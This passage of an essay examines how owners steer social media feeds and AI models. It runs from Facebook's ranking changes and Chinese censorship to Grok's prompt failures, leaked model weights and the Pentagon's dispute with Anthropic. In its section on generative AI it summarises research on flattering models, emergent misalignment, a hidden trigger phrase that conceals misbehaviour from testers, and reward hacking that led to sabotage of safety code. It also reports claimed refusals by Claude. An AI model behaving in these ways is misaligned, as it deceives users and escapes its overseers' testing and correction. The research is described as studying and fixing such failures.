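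The effects differed from those Zuckerberg had announced. The Wall Street Journal (2021) obtained memos in which Facebook's data scientists described "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. They found that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and the new ranking favoured reshares. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

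Political parties made similar complaints. According to Stars and Stripes (2021), a Facebook team reported in April 2019 that European politicians thought the 2018 algorithm change had altered politics "for the worse", and that parties in Poland spoke of a "social civil war" online. One Polish party's staff estimated that the change had shifted their posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own nastiness, but the company's researchers heard much the same from parties in India and Taiwan. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had existed long before 2018, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is true, but it doesn't answer the parties' claim that the ranking had changed what they posted.

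An essay in The New Atlantis applies a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener to social media. Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Facebook wanted meaningful conversations but measured them by counting comments, much as Wells Fargo measured customer loyalty by counting accounts.

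Facebook could change its ranking system, but it did so slowly. Its staff proposed several fixes, and Zuckerberg resisted some of them because he feared that people would use Facebook less, according to Newser's summary. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry emoji in ranking posts to zero. The *Washington Post* later reported that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

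Facebook also reduced the visibility of political posts in 2021. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that changes to the feed caused an immediate and lasting drop in political posts as a share of what people saw, but changed their absolute volume by less than 1 per cent.

### New owners at X and TikTok

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In February 2023 he and President Biden both posted about the Super Bowl, and Biden's post got about three times as many views. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that Musk had engineers work through the night to find out why, and that they then multiplied the ranking scores of his posts by 1,000.

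Smitha Milli and colleagues happened to be collecting users' feeds that month. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) used these data to compare what the same people saw in the ranked feed and in a chronological one. Among 376 users, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, Musk's account appeared in 94 chronological feeds and 179 ranked ones. The president's account, the second most widely seen, appeared in 74 chronological feeds and 68 ranked ones.

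This fits Platformer's report but does not confirm it. More of these users followed Musk than followed anyone else, so a ranking that favours popular accounts would have helped him even without a special order. Efstratiou and colleagues also found that right-leaning accounts gained more from the ranked feed than others did. That difference disappeared once they controlled for verification status, how agitating the accounts' posts were, and whether Musk had replied to or reposted them. It seems Musk could raise other people's visibility by interacting with their posts.

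Before Musk bought Twitter, the company's own researchers compared about two million users and found that the ranked feed already favoured right-leaning politicians. Under Musk, X's default feed showed more from the far-right AfD than from any other German party before the 2025 election, according to *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025). Musk had publicly endorsed the AfD, but the study attributes the imbalance partly to high engagement with the party's posts and partly to factors it could not identify. Musk clearly can favour a party on X, and he has intervened in the answers of Grok, his company's chatbot, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a bias in the feed comes from his orders or from the ordinary working of the ranking.

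The American government forced a change in the ownership of TikTok's American business. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the business or lose access to American app stores. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw, although they published little evidence that it had done so. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it while his officials negotiated a deal, which closed in January 2026. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each took 15 per cent of a new joint venture, and ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent. The venture is to retrain the recommendation software on American users' data.

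ByteDance built TikTok into one of the world's most successful apps but lost control of it in the United States, its largest Western market. The US government chose which other firms and investors would take control, so one elite took the technology from another. Users had no part in the decision. Within days of the takeover, some accused the new owners of suppressing posts critical of Trump. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre.

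### What happens when researchers change the feed

In 2023 *Science* published experiments that academics had run with Meta during the 2020 American election. One experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil ones. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Another experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, and one published in *Nature* reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Neither changed how polarised people were.

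These results made many people doubt that feeds mattered much to politics. But in 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the usual feed contained less misinformation than normal when the researchers compared it with the alternative. The experiments also depended on Meta's cooperation, which researchers can rarely get, as Tucker and Allen note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

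Researchers have since found ways to do without it, and their results are less reassuring. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that moved hostile political posts up or down. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same method to test five new rankings that favoured constructive posts or reliable news.

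| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, for seven weeks in 2023 | Chronological to ranked | Views on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| | | Ranked to chronological | None detected on political views |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X, for seven days in 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party |
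| | | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, Reddit and X, for six months in 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings, pooled | Gap between feelings for the two parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The degrees measure how warmly people say they feel, on a scale from 0 to 100. Individual questions make Gauthier and colleagues' figure easier to judge. Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.

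The lack of any effect in the opposite direction may explain the null results of 2023. X's ranked feed showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Some people began to follow conservative activists they found there, and kept seeing those activists' posts in a chronological feed. If this is right, turning off a ranking is a poor test of the effects it has already had, and an owner who regretted those effects could not undo them just by turning it off, which would be a small instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

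Another possible explanation is that users who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure, and so reacted differently to the same posts. Only about 1,200 participants belonged to this group. The ranked feed did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party, but their estimates are imprecise. The effect of showing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be between 0.15 and about 4 degrees. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes and found statistically significant effects on three. They found none on support for political violence or knowledge of the news, and people in the treatment groups reported slightly worse experiences online. However, they could change feeds only on desktop computers, and most people use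 social media on their phones. A company that changed the ranking for everybody might also change what users post, an effect that no experiment on separate individuals can measure.

X's ranking does not always serve even the simple goal of keeping people active on the site. The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day, as we would expect if Facebook had already tuned its feed to hold attention, but they increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a modelling study of X, found that giving everyone a chronological feed would reduce reposting on average but increase it in about a third of months.

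Together, the experiments show that whoever controls a ranking can move political opinion a little, but not that an owner has done so on purpose. Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking as X had designed it, and nobody outside the company knows whether its conservative tilt was intentional or a by-product of rewarding engagement.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing and burning that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. United Nations investigators said Facebook was useful to people spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The *New York Times* reported that military staff had run pages that seemed to be about pop stars and other celebrities, built up large followings, and used the pages to spread lies about Muslims.

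Facebook could have removed these pages at any time, but it barely knew what was on them. Activists had warned the company for years, yet in early 2015, according to Reuters, only two people reviewing posts for it spoke Burmese. It therefore failed at the first step of control, which is sensing what is happening. In November 2018 it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

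The 2018 ranking change came too late to have contributed to the massacres. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Facebook's earlier ranking had actively spread anti-Rohingya posts because they attracted reactions. This is plausible, but outsiders lack the data to estimate how much less hatred people would have seen in a chronological feed. The army would also have been armed regardless of how Facebook ranked posts.

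Facebook's failure also served another elite, Myanmar's army, which got what it wanted from a platform owned by an American company. Facebook banned the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, in August 2018. When he seized power in February 2021, his government ordered internet providers to block Facebook, which his opponents were using to organise.

### The engineers' memo

In 2021 privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team wrote a memo about new laws that restrict how companies use personal data. They warned that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data, so it could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. They compared the problem to trying to put ink back in its bottle after pouring it into a lake. The news site Motherboard published the memo in April 2022.

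Facebook replied that the memo did not describe all its procedures for complying with privacy law, and that it would be wrong to conclude the company was breaking the law. But two of its engineers had testified in a lawsuit that March. Neither could say where the company kept all the data it held on a user, and one doubted that any single person could.

Most of the failures described so far concern what users did with a platform, but the memo concerns the company's own systems, where we would expect an owner's control to be strongest. Thousands of engineers had each built a part of these systems, and no one had kept a complete record of them. The company still used them to sell advertising extremely well, so its control over the same data was good for one goal and poor for another.

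### What Chinese censors delete

China's government set itself a narrower goal than Zuckerberg did and has come closer to achieving it. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts worked out that goal from what censors removed. For a study published in 2013, they downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites soon after publication, then checked again later and found that about 13 per cent were missing.

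King and colleagues found that Chinese censors removed social media posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. Posts criticising officials and policies were no more likely to be removed than posts praising them.

That study was limited to posts other people had written. In 2014 the three researchers published an experiment in which they wrote posts themselves, varied the content at random, and submitted them to 100 sites. Posts about collective action were again the most likely to be censored. They also set up their own social media site in China and asked the companies that supplied its software how to censor it. In a third study, published in 2017, they used leaked emails from a district propaganda office to estimate that government workers fabricate about 448 million posts a year. Most of these posts praise the country or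 change the subject, often when a protest seems possible, and they rarely argue with critics.

This gives the government considerable control over the effects of social media. It lets people complain, and learns from the complaints which local officials are unpopular, but it intervenes where they might turn into a crowd. It only has to prevent protests, not produce good conversations or contented citizens, and it has police as well as censors to do so. We therefore can't credit the censors alone when no protest follows, just as we could not separate the effect of the Church's lists of banned books from that of its allies' soldiers.

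Control is also incomplete. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in mainland China. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that many users responded by installing software to get round the block, which also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and other sites the government had blocked years earlier. In November 2022, after a fatal fire in Urumqi, people in many cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, and for a few days they posted videos faster than censors could delete them. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, though by then the virus was spreading too widely for lockdowns to stop it. Censors have become less tolerant of criticism since the early 2010s, when King, Pan and Roberts collected the posts they studied.

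### Indifference or lost control

Many critics of social media companies would say the companies never lost control. They would argue that a company that knows about a harm, could reduce it and makes money by leaving it alone has chosen to let other people suffer it. In their view, talk of runaway algorithms gives executives an excuse.

Recent court cases partly support the critics. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, liable for the depression and anxiety of Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, including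 whether the companies had failed to warn of the dangers.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, so the finding implies that the companies could have acted differently. California law allows punitive damages only for the more serious wrongs of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, which is close to a legal definition of indifference.

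The companies argued that a federal law, Section 230, protects them from liability for what users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this argument in June because the case concerned the companies' design choices and the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Her distinction between design and content matches the one between the weights and the posts, since the companies designed features to keep Kaley on their platforms but did not write what she saw there.

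The verdict is limited as evidence because it concerns one person, and Meta and YouTube have both challenged it on appeal (Fortune, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), the companies face thousands of similar claims, and the length of the jury's deliberations showed how hard it is to tell how much of a young person's distress comes from social media.

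A lawsuit against Meta bears on the engineers' memo. Users of Flo, a period-tracking app, sued Meta for receiving their health data through software that Flo's developers had installed. Meta said that its terms forbade developers to send it such data. In August 2025 a San Francisco jury found that Meta had intentionally eavesdropped on the users. A company's poor control over data therefore does not always mean that it obtained the data innocently.

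Whether a harm shows indifference or lost control depends largely on whether the company knew of a practical remedy. It had one for the angry emoji, since changing a single number reduced misinformation without reducing activity. It also had one in Myanmar, where it could easily have hired more Burmese speakers years earlier. Indifference, or at least neglect, explains both cases better than loss of control does. The data systems are different, because by 2021 the engineers thought that repairing them would take years. But the company had created that problem by growing quickly and putting off mapping its data systems.

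The complaints about the 2018 change are harder to classify, because they show a loss of control only if Zuckerberg mainly wanted conversations that were good for people. If he mainly wanted more comments, the result was much closer to what he intended. The essay in The New Atlantis suggests that people who dislike what a machine has done in their name should ask whether their intentions were as pure as they say. Facebook's managers probably wanted both, and they tended to choose engagement when the two conflicted.

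A company that ignores the harms it causes can still lose control, because those harms may provoke people it cannot ignore. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so it takes in $375 million roughly every 16 hours. Thousands of verdicts that large could threaten its control, but so far the courts have made Meta's choices more expensive and left the company free to make them.

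### Schneier's comparison with AI

In *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI shares five features that made social media harmful:

- Advertising: companies that live on it want attention above all else, and a chatbot could slip a paid recommendation into what looks like honest advice.
- Surveillance: advertisers pay more for detailed knowledge of each person, and a personal assistant has to know a great deal about its user.
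- Virality: outrageous posts spread fast, and AI makes them cheaper to produce.
- Lock-in: people stay on a platform because their friends and photographs are there, and they may stay with an assistant because it has learned their habits.
- Monopolisation: a few firms come to dominate and then use their wealth to resist regulation.

Schneier and Sanders think the danger comes from who uses these features, and that none of the features is evil in itself. They believe governments still have time to act, and they recommend competition law, rules that let people take their data to a rival service, and publicly owned AI systems.

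Their first prediction has begun to come true, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The last prediction is more doubtful, even for social media. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that Meta did not have an illegal monopoly, partly because TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors. But competition did not make the companies more careful. Instagram and YouTube were competing for the same children's attention in the years Kaley's lawsuit covered.

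The comparison supports the steering argument more than the fallibility argument, because Schneier and Sanders worry about owners who get what they want. Facebook's 2018 change is a reason to also worry about owners who don't. The company set a measurable target, and millions of people who posted there met it in ways the company had not intended. AI companies also train models on measurable targets, and a model can meet them in unintended ways, as the coin-collecting agent did. But a feed's owner depends on posts that other people write, while an AI company can train the system that writes the answers.

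## Generative AI, 2022 to early 2026: how owners steer models and where that fails

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which software sets during training. Nobody at an AI company writes the model's answers one by one, and engineers can't look up the number that makes it favour a political party and change it, so they have to steer it indirectly.

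### Four ways to steer a model

A model is first trained to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, much of it from the internet. The owner chooses this text and can limit what the model knows by leaving documents out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material on dangerous biology out of the training data of fairly small models. The models then resisted long attempts to teach them the subject, though they could still use the information when someone supplied it in a conversation. Filtering is a much cruder way to change a model's opinions, because the model picks them up from millions of documents that are mostly about other things.

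Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples or judgements. In the method OpenAI described in 2022, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. An answer that scores 2 points higher should therefore win about 88 per cent of the time. The company then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

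The scores can reward the wrong things. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its tests had looked good, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

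Standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, are text the company places before every conversation. Changing them doesn't alter the model's weights. The company can write exactly the instructions it wants, but it can't be sure how the model will apply them to millions of different questions.

The terms of access set who may use the model and for what. A company that runs a model on its own computers can ban an account in minutes, but it may not notice when a customer lies. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them.

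| Means | Time needed to change it | Precision | Can the owner reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months | Low for opinions, better for removing knowledge | Only by training again or going back to an older model |
| Fine-tuning | Days to weeks | Good for general habits, with side effects | Yes, by restoring a saved copy |
| Standing instructions | Minutes | Exact wording, uncertain application | Yes, apart from answers already published |
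| Terms of access | Minutes for an account, months for a large contract | Exact about who has access, weak on use the owner can't see | Yes, unless someone already has the weights |

### Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and advertised its chatbot, Grok, as less "woke" than its competitors. Grok answers questions in public on X, and Musk often complains there about its answers, so outsiders can compare the answers he wanted with the ones Grok gave.

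He started a long way from his goal. In May 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published a study in which about 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models. The participants perceived xAI's models as the second most left-leaning of any company's, after OpenAI's.

The quickest way to change Grok was through its instructions. In February 2025 X users found that an instruction had briefly stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. On 14 May Grok began to bring up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and changed the instructions without authorisation in the early hours,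 but it did not name the person. It promised round-the-clock monitoring and began to publish Grok's instructions.

If xAI's explanation is true, a single employee, rather than the company, briefly controlled what Grok said to millions of people. Some critics suspected Musk, who had made similar claims about South Africa, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change.

Outsiders could see the next change, in early July, because the instructions were public. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that Grok now had instructions to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Another instruction encouraged "politically incorrect" claims if they were well supported. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

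xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. When extremists wrote to it, it replied in kind. Each of these instructions might have seemed harmless to whoever wrote it.

xAI released Grok 4, a new model, the next day. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed that it often looked up Musk's positions before responding, even when asked whether to colonise Mars. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that when users asked what the model "thought", it inferred that it should agree with the company or its owner. When users asked for its surname, it sometimes answered "MechaHitler" because its web searches found stories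 about its own earlier posts. xAI changed the instructions again to stop both behaviours.

Musk could get a particular answer changed very quickly. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he promised to fix the answer by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes (WBUR, 2025). He had less control over Grok's politics in general. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different instructions xAI had used over time (described in The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly those about government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

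Forty-one questions are too few to measure a model's politics precisely, and survey answers may differ from what Grok tells people on X. Still, Musk is unlikely to have wanted the leftward shift. A later test, published by Anthropic in November 2025, compared how evenly chatbots treated matching requests from the left and the right. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, one point above Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and seven above OpenAI's GPT-5. The test measures equal treatment, so a model could score well and still lean to one side when asked for its opinion.

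The July failure did Musk little harm. On 14 July, six days after the posts about Hitler, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI had lost control of its model's behaviour for most of a day but kept its place among the government's chosen suppliers, much as one would expect from the steering argument.

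### Narrow training, broad effects

Musk complained that month that he had spent hours on the instructions, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He said xAI would be far more selective about its training data. Training changes a model more deeply than instructions do, but experiments published in 2025 found that it can also change behaviour nobody was trying to change.

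In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for computer code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws it didn't mention. The examples contained nothing about politics or violence. The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, the model recommended enslaving humanity, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice.

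On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, the model gave such answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6 per cent. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 gives a rate of about 50 per cent for a newer model, GPT-4.1.

The researchers also changed the users' requests to ask for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code stayed the same, but the broad effect disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code, and not just a habit of writing it. In another version, the training examples included flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The resulting model behaved badly about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it, so an owner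 who didn't know the phrase could test the model at length and find nothing wrong.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared at rates of up to 40 per cent, and even in a model with half a billion parameters. At OpenAI, Miles Wang and colleagues found patterns inside GPT-4o that resembled a "toxic persona" and became more active after this kind of training. Training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

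In all these experiments, researchers deliberately trained a model on bad material, which a company would try to avoid. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) came closer to normal practice. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks that Anthropic knew were open to cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. The security-class requests had worked similarly.

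These results support the fallibility argument's claim that developers can't fully predict what their models will do. They also show that an owner who finds the problem can often fix it with little effort. But the owner has to look for it first, and Betley and colleagues came across the effect while studying something else.

### Leaks and open weights

An owner can restore a saved copy of a model on its own computers, but it can't control copies that other people have. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent requests to take copies down, while a programmer, Georgi Gerganov, published software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Meta then made openness its strategy and in July released the next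 version, Llama 2, free for most commercial uses.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 performed about as well as the finished version of OpenAI's model. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as expected.

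DeepSeek also gave up control of R1's behaviour. R1 avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month the American company Perplexity had fine-tuned a copy on about 40,000 prompts and released a version that discussed them. The Chinese government may have wanted its restrictions to remain in every copy of the model, but anyone with the right hardware could remove them.

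Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, a company that relies on having the best model can expect only a short lead before anyone can download something similar. The estimate leaves out models that companies have not released. The gap also depends on a few developers, most of them large companies, that publish their models' weights and could stop.

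### Who owns the computers

Anyone may download R1, but few people can run the full version. Its 671 billion parameters take up about a byte each, so just holding them in memory requires at least nine 80-gigabyte AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. DeepSeek released much smaller versions for ordinary computers, but they are less capable.

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their data set of AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of it, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These shares are rough, because the data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. Spending on AI models is concentrated too. In December 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language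 models, and that open models had only 11 per cent of business use, down from 19 per cent the year before. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in the result. But if its figures are even roughly right, few businesses choose open models even though these are only four months behind, perhaps because companies would rather pay to use the best model on somebody else's computers than run their own.

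Even the leading developers depend on others for computing power. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its prospectus disclosed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion through 2029 on computing capacity from SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO* reported that Musk said he would end the contracts if he thought Anthropic was doing something "really terrible for the world". Anthropic can also end them, with three to six months' notice. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Calls Anthropic's Models 'Great Products,' Jassy Says 'We're Big Believers'* reported that Amazon and Google were due to own about 28 per cent of Anthropic between them, although its prospectus lists both as competitors.

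This is what Strange meant by structural power. Musk could make it much harder for Anthropic to offer Claude to its customers, even though he has no say in how the company trains the model. His power depends on how quickly Anthropic could find the same capacity elsewhere and how much SpaceX needs the income.

### OpenAI's board against its chief executive

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. OpenAI was a non-profit that controlled a for-profit company, a structure its founders had designed so that the board could put the non-profit's mission before investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat or vote on the board.

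Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Many of the signatories also stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned on 22 November, and all but one of the directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal later concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

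The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they lacked the capacity, in Chin and colleagues' sense, to keep a working company without him. The staff could leave and take most of OpenAI's value with them, and Microsoft could supply them with salaries and computers. Altman prevailed because the staff supported him. If they had accepted the dismissal, the non-profit's control might well have worked as its founders had planned.

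The dispute was between members of an elite, and the public had no part in it. It also did not settle who would prevail if a government wanted something the company refused to supply.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, insisted on the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was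 not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The limits in dispute existed only in the contract, and Anthropic would have struggled to check whether the department followed them.

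On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem to contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as too dangerous to use and the second treats its product as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

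Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One covers sabotage by an "adversary". In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under that law, ruling that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The other refers to "any person", and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that this law did not require hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it, so both rulings can stand.

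The appeals court treated Anthropic's training of Claude as a possible risk in itself. Unlike a contract, training stays with the model wherever it is used, so a model trained to refuse certain requests might refuse them in the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

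The evidence for this risk was fairly weak. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents on which the appeals court relied: Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had supposedly objected to a military operation. According to Lin's order, which appears to cover the same incidents, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and Amodei had told the department he had no objection to the operation. But the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it deferred to the government on national security. The dissenting judge thought that this law required malicious intent too.

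Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November. Until the court decides otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its contracts.

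The department has largely done so. In September Michael said that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). It had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Replacing Claude still took time. American forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

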